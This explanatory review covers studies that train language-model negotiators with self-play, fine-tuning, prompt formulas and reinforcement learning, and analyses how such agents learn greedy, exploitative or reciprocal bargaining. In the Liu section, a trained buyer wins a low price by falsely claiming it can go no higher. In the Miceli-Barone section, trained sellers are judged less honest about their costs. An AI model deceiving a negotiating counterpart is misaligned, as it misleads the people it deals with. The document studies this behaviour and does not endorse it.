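When players bargain only over price, each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, so no player can learn to make better trades. A player can learn to hold out, and over five rounds this made deals rarer as prices improved. If the balloon cost the seller $10, Claude 1.3's profit per sale would rise from $5.40 to $6.98, but its total profit would fall if its number of sales dropped by more than about 23 per cent. The average price also leaves out failed talks, so a seller that loses its lowest-priced sales raises its average without getting more from any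 buyer.

### Putting the lesson in the weights

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the model's weights. What the model learns then applies in every later game, even with partners it does not suit, without taking up space in the prompt. Fu and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to fine-tuning. But when Liao, Tomlin and Klein fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its own negotiations in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), deals became far more common.

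They used a game from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which introduced it along with 5,808 dialogues between people. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each. Because the values differ, some trades are better than others. For example, a player who values only hats can give up the balls without losing points. After talking, both players separately state the division. If their answers conflict, neither scores.

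Lewis and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the human dialogues, then had one copy practise against a frozen one, because updating both made their language drift away from human language. Their strongest agent, which also simulated how a conversation might continue before choosing each message, scored 8.3 points against the imitator and reached agreement in 94.4 per cent of games. Against people it scored 4.6 and reached agreement in only 57.2 per cent. The plain imitator had scored 4.7 against people, so harder bargaining did not raise the agent's score, while its human partners' average fell from 5.8 to 4.2. Rephrasing the same demand worked on the imitator, but people often walked away when the agent did this.

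Liao and colleagues instead updated both sides. Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and the researchers kept each player's dialogue only if its score was above average. They fine-tuned the model on those dialogues and repeated the process up to ten times. If a player's items are worth X points to it and its partner's are worth Y to the partner, the player's reward is

X + λY

The experiments used three goals, set by the value of λ. With λ at 0, each player tries to maximize only its own points, though both still need a deal. With λ at 1, both try to maximize their combined points, and with λ at −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

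The next table shows results before and after training for the first two goals. A deal is efficient here if no other division would give one player more without giving the other less. The last column is the rate of efficient deals divided by the rate of agreement.

| Goal and partner | Average score | Games with agreement | Deals that were efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points, with a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 32% → 48% |
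| Own points, with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 67% → 64% |
| Joint points, with a copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 85% → 98% |
| Joint points, with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 50% → 59% |

Agents playing for their own points did not learn to make better trades with people, since the share of efficient deals hardly changed. Their scores against people rose with training, but not when Liao and colleagues excluded games without a deal, so the agents did not learn to win more from each deal either.

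The model mostly learned to finish a negotiation. Before training, it often invented items or submitted a proposal that contradicted what it had just agreed. The share of such inconsistent messages fell from 27 to 6 per cent when agents played for their own points. GPT-4 scored 4.3 in the same game without training, so the large improvement partly reflects how badly GPT-3.5 started. A current model that already finishes nearly every negotiation would have much less to gain from this training.

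Agents playing for joint points found better trades, at least with copies of themselves. They often told each other their exact values, which is sensible when both want the highest total but risky otherwise.

### Habits that only a copy shares

The cooperative model's score against people peaked at 11.6 and declined before the tenth round of training. The 64 per cent agreement rate comes from that round. At that rate, with a best possible average of 15 points, the score had probably fallen to 9.6 or less.

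In another experiment, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on negotiations generated by GPT-4 before starting self-play. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, the model's score with a copy of itself barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. People played only 1,175 games in total across many versions of the model, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

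Under the third goal, where one player gains only what the other loses, the agents developed a private habit of submitting the items their partner should receive instead of their own.

Suppose the pool holds three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that A takes two books and a hat while B takes the rest. If both submit the other's share, the two proposals still add up to the pool, and the program accepts them. But if B is a stranger who submits its own share, both proposals list one book, one hat and one ball, and the deal fails because they do not add up to the pool. Liao and colleagues found that these agents did not improve against GPT-4 and failed to agree in roughly 95 per cent of preliminary games with people.

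A simplified calculation shows how filtering can build such a habit. Suppose a model submits the partner's share with probability p, and the only way to fail is for the two copies to use different methods. The successful games then use the inverted method with probability

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If the model learns to imitate only those games and p starts at 60 per cent, p rises to 69, 83 and then 96 per cent over three rounds. The model's rate of agreement with a copy of itself rises from 52 to 93 per cent, while its rate of agreement with a stranger that submits its own share falls from 40 to 4 per cent. If p had started at 40 per cent, the same process would have produced the ordinary method, with the same success in self-play.

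Similar training could establish an unequal division in the demand game. Two copies might learn that player 1 asks for 70 and player 2 for 30, because those demands never clash. As player 1, the model would clash with any newcomer who asked for 50. Freezing one side, as Lewis and colleagues did, prevents the two from changing together, but the learner can still adapt to the weaknesses of its frozen partner.

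### Advice as a formula

The later method of Oh and colleagues, called MERIT feedback, has no critic and no replay. The buyer gets a scoring formula in its prompt and uses it to judge possible deals in its private reasoning:

score = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

CS is the share of the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's cost that the buyer would keep. NP is the drop from the asking price to the current price, as a share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost. AR measures how closely the item matches the one the buyer wanted, and equals 1 when only one item is for sale. The weights come from a survey in which people chose the better of two negotiations. The buyer has to estimate the seller's cost because it does not know it.

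For a camera with an asking price of $550, a buyer's limit of $500 and a cost of $400, buying at $450 scores 2.20. Buying at $500 leaves the buyer no profit but still scores 1.40, while failing to buy scores 0. A buyer following the formula should turn down $500 to try for $450 only if its chance of getting $450 is above 64 per cent. A buyer that cared only about profit would try however small the chance, since it gains nothing at $500.

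Oh and colleagues compared the formula with two baselines. ReAct is a standard prompt that has the model reason before it acts. OG-Narrator raises the buyer's offers on a fixed schedule from half the buyer's budget to the full budget. Each buyer faced a DeepSeek V3.2 seller with one item for sale. The table shows the buyer's average profit, counting failed talks as zero, and the share of talks that ended in a deal.

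| Buyer | ReAct | OG-Narrator | MERIT formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.5 (99.6%) | $25.1 (50.4%) | $30.7 (99.1%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $14.4 (100%) | $6.3 (12.2%) | $24.1 (99.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.1 (99.8%) | $40.6 (67.1%) | $19.6 (99.8%) |

Buyers using the formula got lower prices than those using ReAct with almost no loss of deals, which Fu and colleagues' players could not do. But Sonnet 4.5 earned twice as much with the fixed schedule as with the formula, even though a third of its talks failed. The formula's large reward for any deal may have made Sonnet settle too readily.

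A GPT-4o buyer did about as well without the exact formula. Telling it to consider the seller's likely cost and flexibility raised its score for a single item from 1.12 to 1.64, compared with 1.61 with the formula. The researchers had derived that instruction from negotiations that used the formula, so the two methods are related. Both probably help by reminding the buyer to think about the other side.

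Oh and colleagues also tested updating a model's weights, by fine-tuning OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on buyers' turns from dialogues that people had preferred. They trained it in a single stage on fixed data, without alternating between players.

| gpt-oss-20b as buyer | Score, one item | Score, several items | Deals, several items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.33 | 0.99 | 65.3% |
| Formula in the prompt | 1.41 | 1.41 | 86.6% |
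| Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.46 | 93.1% |

The training dialogues all came from markets with several items, and that is where fine-tuning helped. The benefit carried over to the DeepSeek seller, which had not appeared in the training data. Most of the benefit came from closing more deals, since the score per deal (the score divided by the deal rate) rose only from 1.51 to 1.57.

Advice can also come from an equilibrium calculation. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) had a program choose the tone of each message in a fruit-trading game and pass it to Google's PaLM 2 as an instruction. They then trained a small network to imitate the program in new games. Given a choice between the guided and the ordinary model, players would pick the guided one about 76 per cent of the time in fruit trading, but only 44 per cent when scheduling meetings.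 The language model's weights stayed fixed.

### Training a guess about the partner

*EpiAgent* (2026) makes guessing about the partner a separate part of training. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, plays both buyer and seller and haggles over items from Craigslist for up to ten turns. Each side has a private target price, price limit and bargaining style, which can be patient, balanced or urgent. Patient bargainers concede slowly and urgent ones quickly. Before each move, the agent writes down a guess about its partner's style and prices, then chooses an action with that guess in its prompt.

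The training switches every ten iterations between improving the guesses and improving the actions, for about 120 iterations in all. To train the guesses without revealing the partner's private information, the researchers reward a guess that makes the partner's next response easier to predict:

reward = log P(next response | history, own action, guess)

The same language model calculates this probability, which the researchers adjust for response length. In the other phase, the model learns from its own payoff, with a bonus for varied actions.

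A player's payoff is 1 if it trades at its target, 0 if it trades at its limit or makes no deal, and negative if it accepts a price worse than its limit. The next table shows each method's average payoff against five opponents, including a copy of itself. Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its own play, and Hypothetical Minds prompts the agent to form theories about its partner. The fourth method has the same kind of payoff training as EpiAgent but makes no separate guess.

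| Method | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Reflexion | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Hypothetical Minds | −0.20 | 0.23 |
| ReAct with payoff training | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| EpiAgent | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The three untrained buyers would have done better buying nothing. ReAct and Hypothetical Minds made no invalid moves as buyers, so their losses came from paying more than their own limits. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from buyers staying within their limits more often. Training the guesses also helped, since EpiAgent's average as a seller fell from 0.32 to 0.20 when the researchers trained only the actions.

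To find out how the finished agent used its guesses about its partner's style, the researchers replaced them with either a random style or the partner's true style. These games were all against ReAct.

| Information about the partner | EpiAgent as buyer | EpiAgent as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Random style | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Its own guess | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| True style | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Without a good guess, the buyer lost nearly all of its gain, which would make sense if it had learned when to wait for a concession. The seller lost very little, so most of its advantage came from a way of bargaining that worked whatever the partner's style. The payoffs alone cannot show whether the seller demanded more or conceded later.

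EpiAgent did at least as well on average against the five opponents as it did against its own copy, so its skill did not depend on habits that work only between copies, like those Liao and colleagues found. But every opponent ran on the same Qwen model and used the same three styles. During training, the agent also judged its guesses by how it expected a partner to respond, and that partner was always itself. A person, or a model from another developer, might not fit any of the three styles.

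## Reinforcement learning on the negotiator's own payoff

A developer can also train a negotiator on its payoff alone, without a critic or examples of good bargaining. The model plays many negotiations, a program calculates its payoff in each, and training makes the moves from its better games more likely. Most recent studies do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which finds the demands that earn the most against whichever partner the model meets in training. The same method can therefore teach very different demands, depending on the partner and on how much the model loses when a deal fails.

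### From a payoff to a habit

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained buyers and sellers in four steps:

1. Take one negotiation, with a given item and a price limit for each side, and have the model play it eight times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the eight games differ.
2. Give each game a reward, R, that depends on the share the model won.
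3. Compare each game with the group:

   advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

4. Change the weights so that whatever the model wrote in games with a positive advantage becomes likelier, and whatever it wrote in games with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A cap on each change and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the steps small.

Suppose a model plays a one-round demand game four times against a partner that always asks for 50 of the 100 tokens.

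| Model's demand | Payoff | Payoff minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | +5 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 50 | +15 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 50 | +15 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 0 | −35 | −1.70 |

The model becomes much less likely to ask for 60 and more likely to ask for 50. It also becomes slightly more likely to ask for 40, because the clash pulled the average payoff down to 35. As clashes become rare, the average rises towards 50 and a demand of 40 starts to earn less than average. Against a partner that always asks for 30, the same steps would lead the model to ask for 70, because the calculation doesn't include the partner's payoff.

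### Greed in repeated splitting games

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used this kind of training on ten-round games in which each agent can see what happened earlier. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, with each player maximising its own total points. They credited each move with the points that followed it, rather than giving the whole game one score, and compared games that started from the same random draws.

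One of the three games is the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves relabelled A and B to keep the models from recognising it. In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round without exchanging messages. Each hat, book or ball is worth either 1 or 10 points to an agent. The values change each round, and both agents can see them. In the third game, Trust-and-Split, the agents divide ten coins that are worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 to the other. Each agent holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the agent with the winning hand gets the higher value, so they have to talk to find out which of them values the coins more.

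In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy level and then fell back. The Llama and Gemma models scored poorly in those games from the start and moved directly to greedy play, so greed did not always come from losing cooperation that the models already had.

The agents in Split No-Comm learned to ask for every item, including those worth more to the partner. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then each asked for all ten coins. They earned an average of 27.5 points a round. They would have earned 50 by always giving the coins to the agent who valued them more.

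### A rule under which asking for more always pays

When demands exceed the supply in the two splitting games, the program shares the items in proportion to the demands. If there are q items and the two agents ask for pₐ and p_b, the first receives

q × pₐ / max(q, pₐ + p_b)

Suppose one agent asks for 10 of 10 items and the other asks for 5. The demands add up to 15, so the first gets 10 × 10/15, or 6.7 items, and the second gets 3.3. In the demand game, the same two demands would leave both agents with nothing.

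| Demands for 10 items | Received in the splitting games | Received in the demand game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 10 and 5 | 6.7 and 3.3 | 0 and 0 |
| 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |

When the agents' combined demands don't exceed the supply, an agent receives one more item for each extra item it asks for. When they do exceed it, asking for more still gets the agent a larger fraction of the items. So within a round, an agent should ask for all ten, whatever its partner does and however little it values them.

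This makes Split No-Comm a prisoner's dilemma. The next table compares a greedy agent with a fair one by average points per round. The fair agent asks for everything it values more than its partner does, nothing that its partner values more, and half of the rest.

| First agent / second agent | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Fair / fair | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| Greedy / fair | 141.7 | 68.3 |
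| Greedy / greedy | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Two greedy agents still reach 65 per cent efficiency. They waste no items and lose efficiency only because half of each kind goes to the agent that values it less.

The collapse into greed is weak evidence about which shares a trained pair would settle on in the demand game, because the same demands would earn nothing there. Training an agent on its own payoff would quickly teach it to avoid clashing demands. The pair could then reach any of the exact divisions, and the models' opening habits would probably determine which one. Piche and colleagues did show that this training removes restraint when greed earns more in every round, even in a game long enough for the partner to retaliate.

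### Advantage Alignment

A fair agent that turns greedy gains about 14 points in that round. If its partner then turns greedy for good, it loses 45 points in each later round, so the threat of retaliation should be more than enough to keep both agents fair. But a model learns to avoid provoking retaliation only if its training partner retaliates, and two copies that don't retaliate at the start have little chance to learn to do so from each other.

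*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for small neural networks that makes mutually beneficial moves more likely when the interaction has been going well. It is a form of opponent shaping, which trains an agent to influence what its partner learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests a different opponent-shaping method on language models, using it both to exploit a partner and to encourage cooperation.

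Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models. Let A₁(t) be how much better the first agent's results were from round t onwards than in comparable games, and let A₂(t) be the same for its partner. Ordinary training credits the agent's move in round t with A₁(t). Advantage Alignment credits it with

A₁(t) + β γ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing. When it is positive, training favours moves that help the partner, and when it is negative, training favours moves that hurt the partner.

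In a simple example, a greedy move gains the agent 0.5 and loses its partner 1. The example uses β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for Split No-Comm, and assumes only one earlier round to keep the sum short.

| Agent's result in the earlier round | Added term | Total credit for the greedy move |
|---|---|---|
| Better than usual (+1) | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Worse than usual (−1) | +0.81 | +1.31 |

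Training thus discourages the greedy move after a good round and strongly encourages it after a bad one. The formula uses the agent's own results, not the partner's actions, as a sign of how the partner has behaved, which works only if luck has little effect on those results. Comparing games with the same random draws reduces the effect of luck, because every game in the group then has the same item values.

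The method needs both agents' payoffs during training, but the trained agent plays without seeing its partner's payoffs. Piche and colleagues also had the agent play an earlier version of itself in half of its training games, so that it would not adapt only to its current behavior.

### How reciprocal the agents became

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B in this way eight times for each game. In Split No-Comm, the agents averaged 109.8 points a round against copies of themselves, or 86 per cent of the maximum, compared with 82.5 points for greedy agents. Two of the eight runs still produced greedy agents. If those two earned 82.5, the other six averaged about 119, or 93 per cent of the maximum.

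The agents stopped cooperating with a partner that always asked for everything. They earned 82.0 against it, almost as much as they would have by being greedy from the start, while an agent that stayed fair would have earned 68.3. They could also resume cooperating after a partner had been greedy. In one game, the partner turned greedy in round two, and the agent made greedy demands in rounds three and four before returning to fair ones.

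The agents were not pure reciprocators, however. With an always-fair partner, they averaged 134.0 and the partner 102.7, although mutual fairness would have given each side 127.5. The two greedy runs could account for part of this gap. Removing two fully greedy agents from the averages leaves about 131 for the agents and 114 for the partner, so the other six probably also took some advantage of a partner that never retaliated.

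The strongest evidence of reciprocity comes from Trust-and-Split, where Piche and colleagues used plain GRPO to train a new agent against a frozen copy of the Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent was rewarded only for its own points, yet it learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, however, learned to exploit its partner.

Rewarding both agents for their joint total did not produce this behaviour. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned 49.9 of a possible 50 points with one another, but only 17.5 with a greedy partner, which earned 50.6. They had learned to give coins to whichever agent valued them more, and had no reason to stop when their partner did not reciprocate. Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

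The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version three times. Without the added term, every run turned greedy. Without earlier versions as partners, the Split No-Comm average fell from 111.4 to 82.7. If each run had the full method's one in four chance of turning greedy, all three would do so less than 2 per cent of the time, so training with earlier versions probably helped there. It made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split.

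Some of the failures may have had little to do with strategy. In the failed runs, the models' language gradually degraded until it no longer followed the required format. Three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, ended in malformed output, though the researchers had kept the settings they chose for Qwen. Setting β too high let agents increase the added term by making their own results worse.

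Advantage Alignment might behave quite differently in a demand game. There, the added term could act within a round only through clashing demands, discouraging them after good rounds and encouraging them after bad ones. An agent could learn to retaliate with demands that make it lose tokens too, and nobody has tested how long a pair of such agents would keep clashing.

### A buyer and a seller it cannot change

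A partner that doesn't learn gives the agent a steadier target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over Amazon products with a seller whose weights stayed fixed. Both ran on Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters. If the buyer has a budget of B, the seller has a cost of C and they agree on a price of P, the buyer's reward is

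(B − P) / |B − C|

If the buyer's budget is $500 and the seller's cost is $400, the buyer earns a reward of 0.7 for paying $430 and 0 for paying the full $500. Dividing the buyer's savings by the gap between budget and cost makes a cheap book count as much as an expensive camera. If the cost is above the budget, any deal loses the buyer money and earns a negative reward. The buyer earns 0 if the talks fail. If it offers more than its budget or breaks the format, the talks end and it earns −1. A program blocks any price below the seller's cost, so the buyer cannot profit from a seller that mistakenly agrees to one.

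Liu and colleagues describe four phases over 60 iterations of training:

- In iterations 0 to 12, the buyer's opening offers fell sharply from close to its budget, and it took a larger share of each deal.
- In iterations 12 to 20, the openings became so low that talks often ended in deadlock. The deal rate reached its lowest point and conversations their greatest length.
- From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and deals recovered.
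- From iteration 30 to 60, its openings fell again, but this time about 90 per cent of talks still ended in a deal.

The buyer's reward stopped rising during the deadlock but did not fall sharply, because a few very good deals made up for many failures. A buyer that took 80 per cent of the gain in half of its talks would earn 0.40 on average, about the same as a buyer that took 44 per cent of the gain in 92 per cent of its talks.

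The trained buyer ended with a high share and a high deal rate. The table shows results on 128 products the buyer had not seen, against the seller it had trained with. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals | Share of the gain per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |

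In one negotiation over a beauty product with a list price of $70, the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and bought at that price after falsely claiming that it could go no higher.

The trained buyer kept an advantage against a stronger seller, though a smaller one. With GPT-5.4 selling, it reached a deal in 75 per cent of talks and earned an average of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for a GPT-5.4 buyer. The paper also gives 0.41 as the buyer's share per deal, but the two figures cannot both be right if the buyer earned nothing in the quarter of talks that ended without a deal. If 0.41 is the share per deal, the average reward was closer to 0.31, still well above the GPT-5.4 buyer's. When the original seller was instructed to refuse nearly every offer, the trained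 buyer's reward fell to 0.12.

Each training episode is a separate negotiation, and the seller has no memory of earlier deals, so a buyer that opens at $10 risks only the current sale. A shopkeeper who met the same buyer every week could start with a higher price or refuse to deal, but the buyer never had to learn to avoid that in training.

### Training that made a negotiator softer

Bergemann and colleagues also trained on separate negotiations, but their models asked for little more after training than before. The buyer and seller each have a private price limit, and in about a third of cases no price suits both. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then applied GRPO with GPT-4.1 as the fixed partner.

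The table shows results against GPT-4.1 when a mutually profitable price existed. Each cell gives the model's share of the gain per deal, with the deal rate in brackets.

| Model and role | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22% (70%) | 41% (86%) | 20% (70%) |
| 8B seller | 33% (80%) | 61% (70%) | 32% (78%) |
| 14B buyer | 23% (97%) | 45% (72%) | 22% (96%) |
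| 14B seller | 39% (97%) | 58% (49%) | 40% (99%) |

After imitation training, the models held out for better terms but usually closed fewer deals. After GRPO, they closed more deals again but lost the better terms. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gives no payoff for walking away, even when that is the right decision, and does not penalise a model for accepting a loss. For example, when no suitable price existed, the 8B seller agreed to a losing deal with o3-mini, an OpenAI model it had not met in training, in 0.25 per cent of cases after imitation and 6.5 per cent after GRPO.

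Their explanation is incomplete, because holding out often earned a larger share. With failed talks counted as zero, the 8B buyer's average share fell from about 35 per cent after imitation to 14 per cent after GRPO. The 8B seller's share fell from 43 to 25 per cent and the 14B buyer's from 32 to 21. Only the 14B seller, which had lost half its deals, gained from becoming more agreeable. Training that maximised the models' own payoff should have kept the other three firm.

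Bergemann and colleagues rewarded more than payoff. A model could earn at most 1 point for its share, but up to 1.5 points for writing valid commands and making consistent offers. Pursuing those points could have made the models bargain less hard, though the researchers did not test a reward without them. It is also odd that the results returned so close to those of the untrained models, since the training penalized drifting from the imitation-trained ones.

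Liu and colleagues also gave a reward of 0 for a failed negotiation, yet their buyer became much tougher. So a zero payoff for walking away does not by itself make a negotiator soft. The two studies also differ in model size, partner and starting point, and no experiment has changed only the reward.

### Naming prices at the same time

In both of these studies, a negotiator can see an offer before answering it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) used rules much closer to the demand game. The buyer and seller have up to six rounds, and in each round they simultaneously name a price and attach a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they try again, and if they never trade, neither earns anything.

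Suppose the seller's cost is $1 and the buyer would pay up to $2. A buyer that offers $1.40 is demanding 60 cents of the $1 gain, and a seller that asks for $1.30 is demanding 30 cents. These demands add up to less than $1, so they trade at $1.35. Unlike in the demand game, the two sides share the 10 cents that neither demanded, and if their demands add up to more than the gain, they can try again unless it was the last round.

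The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on its own payoff, using GRPO and a similar method, CISPO. They first trained one role at a time against an untrained partner. When only the trained side knew both price limits, training the buyer lowered the agreed price by about 45 per cent of the gain, and training the seller raised it by 35 to 47 per cent of the gain.

They also trained the two roles together, with one set of added weights for both. The model learned to bargain hard in both roles rather than meet in the middle, and its effect as a seller was two to three times larger than as a buyer. When the trained model played itself, prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer talks ended in a deal. In the CISPO version, when only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's average payoff rose by 15 per cent of the available gain and the buyer's fell by 22 per cent, so 7 per cent of the gain was lost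 in failed talks.

Two copies of the same model can therefore learn unequal demands through self-play if they can tell their roles apart. The pair also lost deals, so the result was less efficient than a steady 70/30 split. The agents kept no memory between negotiations, so a buyer could not punish a seller for demanding too much in the previous one.

An AI judge also rated the trained sellers as less honest about their costs, though the reward did not measure honesty. The gains did not always come from deception. When the researchers removed the messages, the trained buyer lost nearly all its price advantage in the condition they tested. The trained seller kept its higher prices but reached a deal in 2.5 per cent of talks instead of 63 per cent. This gives some support to Liu and colleagues' view that their buyer learned to persuade. They based that view on transcripts and longer conversations,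 and did not test what happened when the buyer could only name prices.

### Opening high and then conceding

Newer and larger models also learn to open with strong demands. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Gemma 4 as sellers of contracts with seven to ten terms. The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then negotiated with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The reward ranged from 0 for a seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and was −0.3 for no deal.

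The 31-billion-parameter seller named terms in its first message in 26 per cent of negotiations before training and in 99.7 per cent after training with larger learning steps. Those opening proposals would have been worth an average of 0.76 to the seller if buyers had accepted them unchanged. The seller opened high and then made concessions, so the final deals were worth about 0.13 less to it. Tabacof and Joglekar warn that the openings may not have caused the improvement, since the 4.5-billion-parameter seller improved most and seldom opened with terms.

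A seller can raise its own payoff by more than the buyer loses, because the two sides can value the terms differently. Buyers lost about 90 per cent of what the two largest sellers gained with small learning steps, but about half with larger steps, where the rest of the gain came from better trades.

Increasing the step size further produced a less useful skill. The smallest seller, trained with steps ten times the original size, improved mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same family as its practice partners. In failed talks, it kept making offers without conceding anything. A developer that had tested it only against OpenAI's models would have overestimated how well it could bargain.

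The table compares what each kind of training taught the agents to ask for.

| Training | Partner in training | Payoff for no deal | Demands learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piche, plain GRPO | Its own copy | Cannot happen | Everything in every round |
| Piche, Advantage Alignment | Current and earlier copies | Cannot happen | Mostly what it values more, everything after greed |
| Liu | Fixed seller | 0 | Very low first price, then concessions |
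| Bergemann, imitation | None | None | Holds out, often losing the deal |
| Bergemann, GRPO | Fixed GPT-4.1 | 0, plus points for format | Close to the untrained model's |
| Miceli-Barone, joint | Its own copy | 0 | Hard in both roles, hardest as seller |
| Tabacof, larger sellers | Two fixed buyers | −0.3 | Ambitious first proposal, then concessions |

A penalty for failure should make a negotiator more careful. Suppose a safe proposal is sure to earn 0.5, while a bolder one earns 0.8 if the partner accepts and ends the talks if not. If no deal earns 0, the bolder proposal has the higher expected payoff when the chance of acceptance is above 63 per cent. If no deal earns −0.3, that threshold rises to 73 per cent. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers could still open boldly because a refusal rarely ended the talks, and they had up to 12 rounds to lower their prices. An agent in a single round of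 the demand game cannot revise its demand.

Only Piche and colleagues' agents played the same partner again after receiving a payoff. The other agents could learn how far to push within one negotiation, but not what a partner who had lost most of the gain would demand in the next. A direct test would be to have Liu and colleagues' buyer haggle with the same seller over ten products in a row, with the seller keeping a record of past sales.

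## How hard bargainers exploit accommodating ones

A trained buyer that opens at $10 does well only against a seller that gives way, but giving way is sometimes the best choice. If a partner will never ask for less than 70 of 100 tokens, taking 30 is better than taking nothing, and the two have an unequal convention. Exploitation is a lasting gain that one side takes from a partner that could do better by resisting. The victim is usually an accommodating bargainer, an agent that concedes to reach a deal even when holding out would get it more.

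The demands alone do not show whether one agent exploited the other. Suppose agent A asks for 70 in all ten rounds, while agent B asks for 50 once and for 30 after that. B finishes with 270 tokens. If A would have kept asking for 70 whatever B did, B could not have gained by holding out. If A would have dropped to 50 after three clashes, B could have held at 50 and finished with 350, and in that case A exploited B. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to make B resist and see what A does.

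### A partner that rewards greed

An agent that always makes the best reply to its partner's last demand is easy to exploit. Suppose B opens at 50 and then asks for whatever A's last demand left. If A asks for the same amount above 50 in every round, A loses the first round because the demands clash, then gets its full demand in the other nine rounds.

| A's demand in every round | A's total | B's total |
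|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 60 | 540 | 360 |
| 70 | 630 | 270 |
| 90 | 810 | 90 |

A demand of 55 would not quite make up for what A lost in the clash. From 56 upwards, each extra token A demands adds nine to its total and takes nine from B's. Each of B's replies is correct if A will repeat its demand. But B mistakenly treats the demand as fixed, when A may be making it only because B gives way.

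A longer memory slows this down. Suppose the only possible demands are 30, 50 and 70, the pair has played ten rounds at 50/50, and B bases its demands on how often A has made each demand so far. When A switches to 70, B keeps asking for 50 until 50s make up less than 60 per cent of A's record, which takes seven clashes. A gives up 350 tokens in those rounds and then gains an extra 20 a round, so it needs 18 more rounds to come out ahead. This delay protects B in a short game but not in one of 100 rounds. A model that gives too much weight to the latest round would have less protection.

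B could also adopt a reservation value, a minimum it will accept, of 40 tokens. Once A discovers this, it can get at most 60. But if A sticks to 70, every round ends in a clash and B loses the 30 tokens it could have had. The fixed limit is better for B than settling for 30 only if the chance that A comes down to 60 is above 75 per cent, and the chance must be higher still to make up for the tokens B loses in clashes before then.

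### Cooperators among greedy agents

Piche and colleagues' coin game, Trust-and-Split, gives a clearer case, because an agent there earns more points by resisting even if its partner never changes. The table shows what each kind of agent earned per round with each kind of partner. The cooperators were trained to maximize the pair's combined points, and the greedy agents to maximize their own. The reciprocators were trained with Advantage Alignment.

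| Agent | With a cooperator | With a greedy agent | With a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocator | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

A cooperator with a greedy partner earned 17.5 points a round, but could have earned 27.5 by asking for all ten coins every time. The greedy agent earned 50.6 points a round, only 0.7 more than each agent earns when two cooperators play together. Its partner earned about 32 points a round less than it would have with another cooperator.

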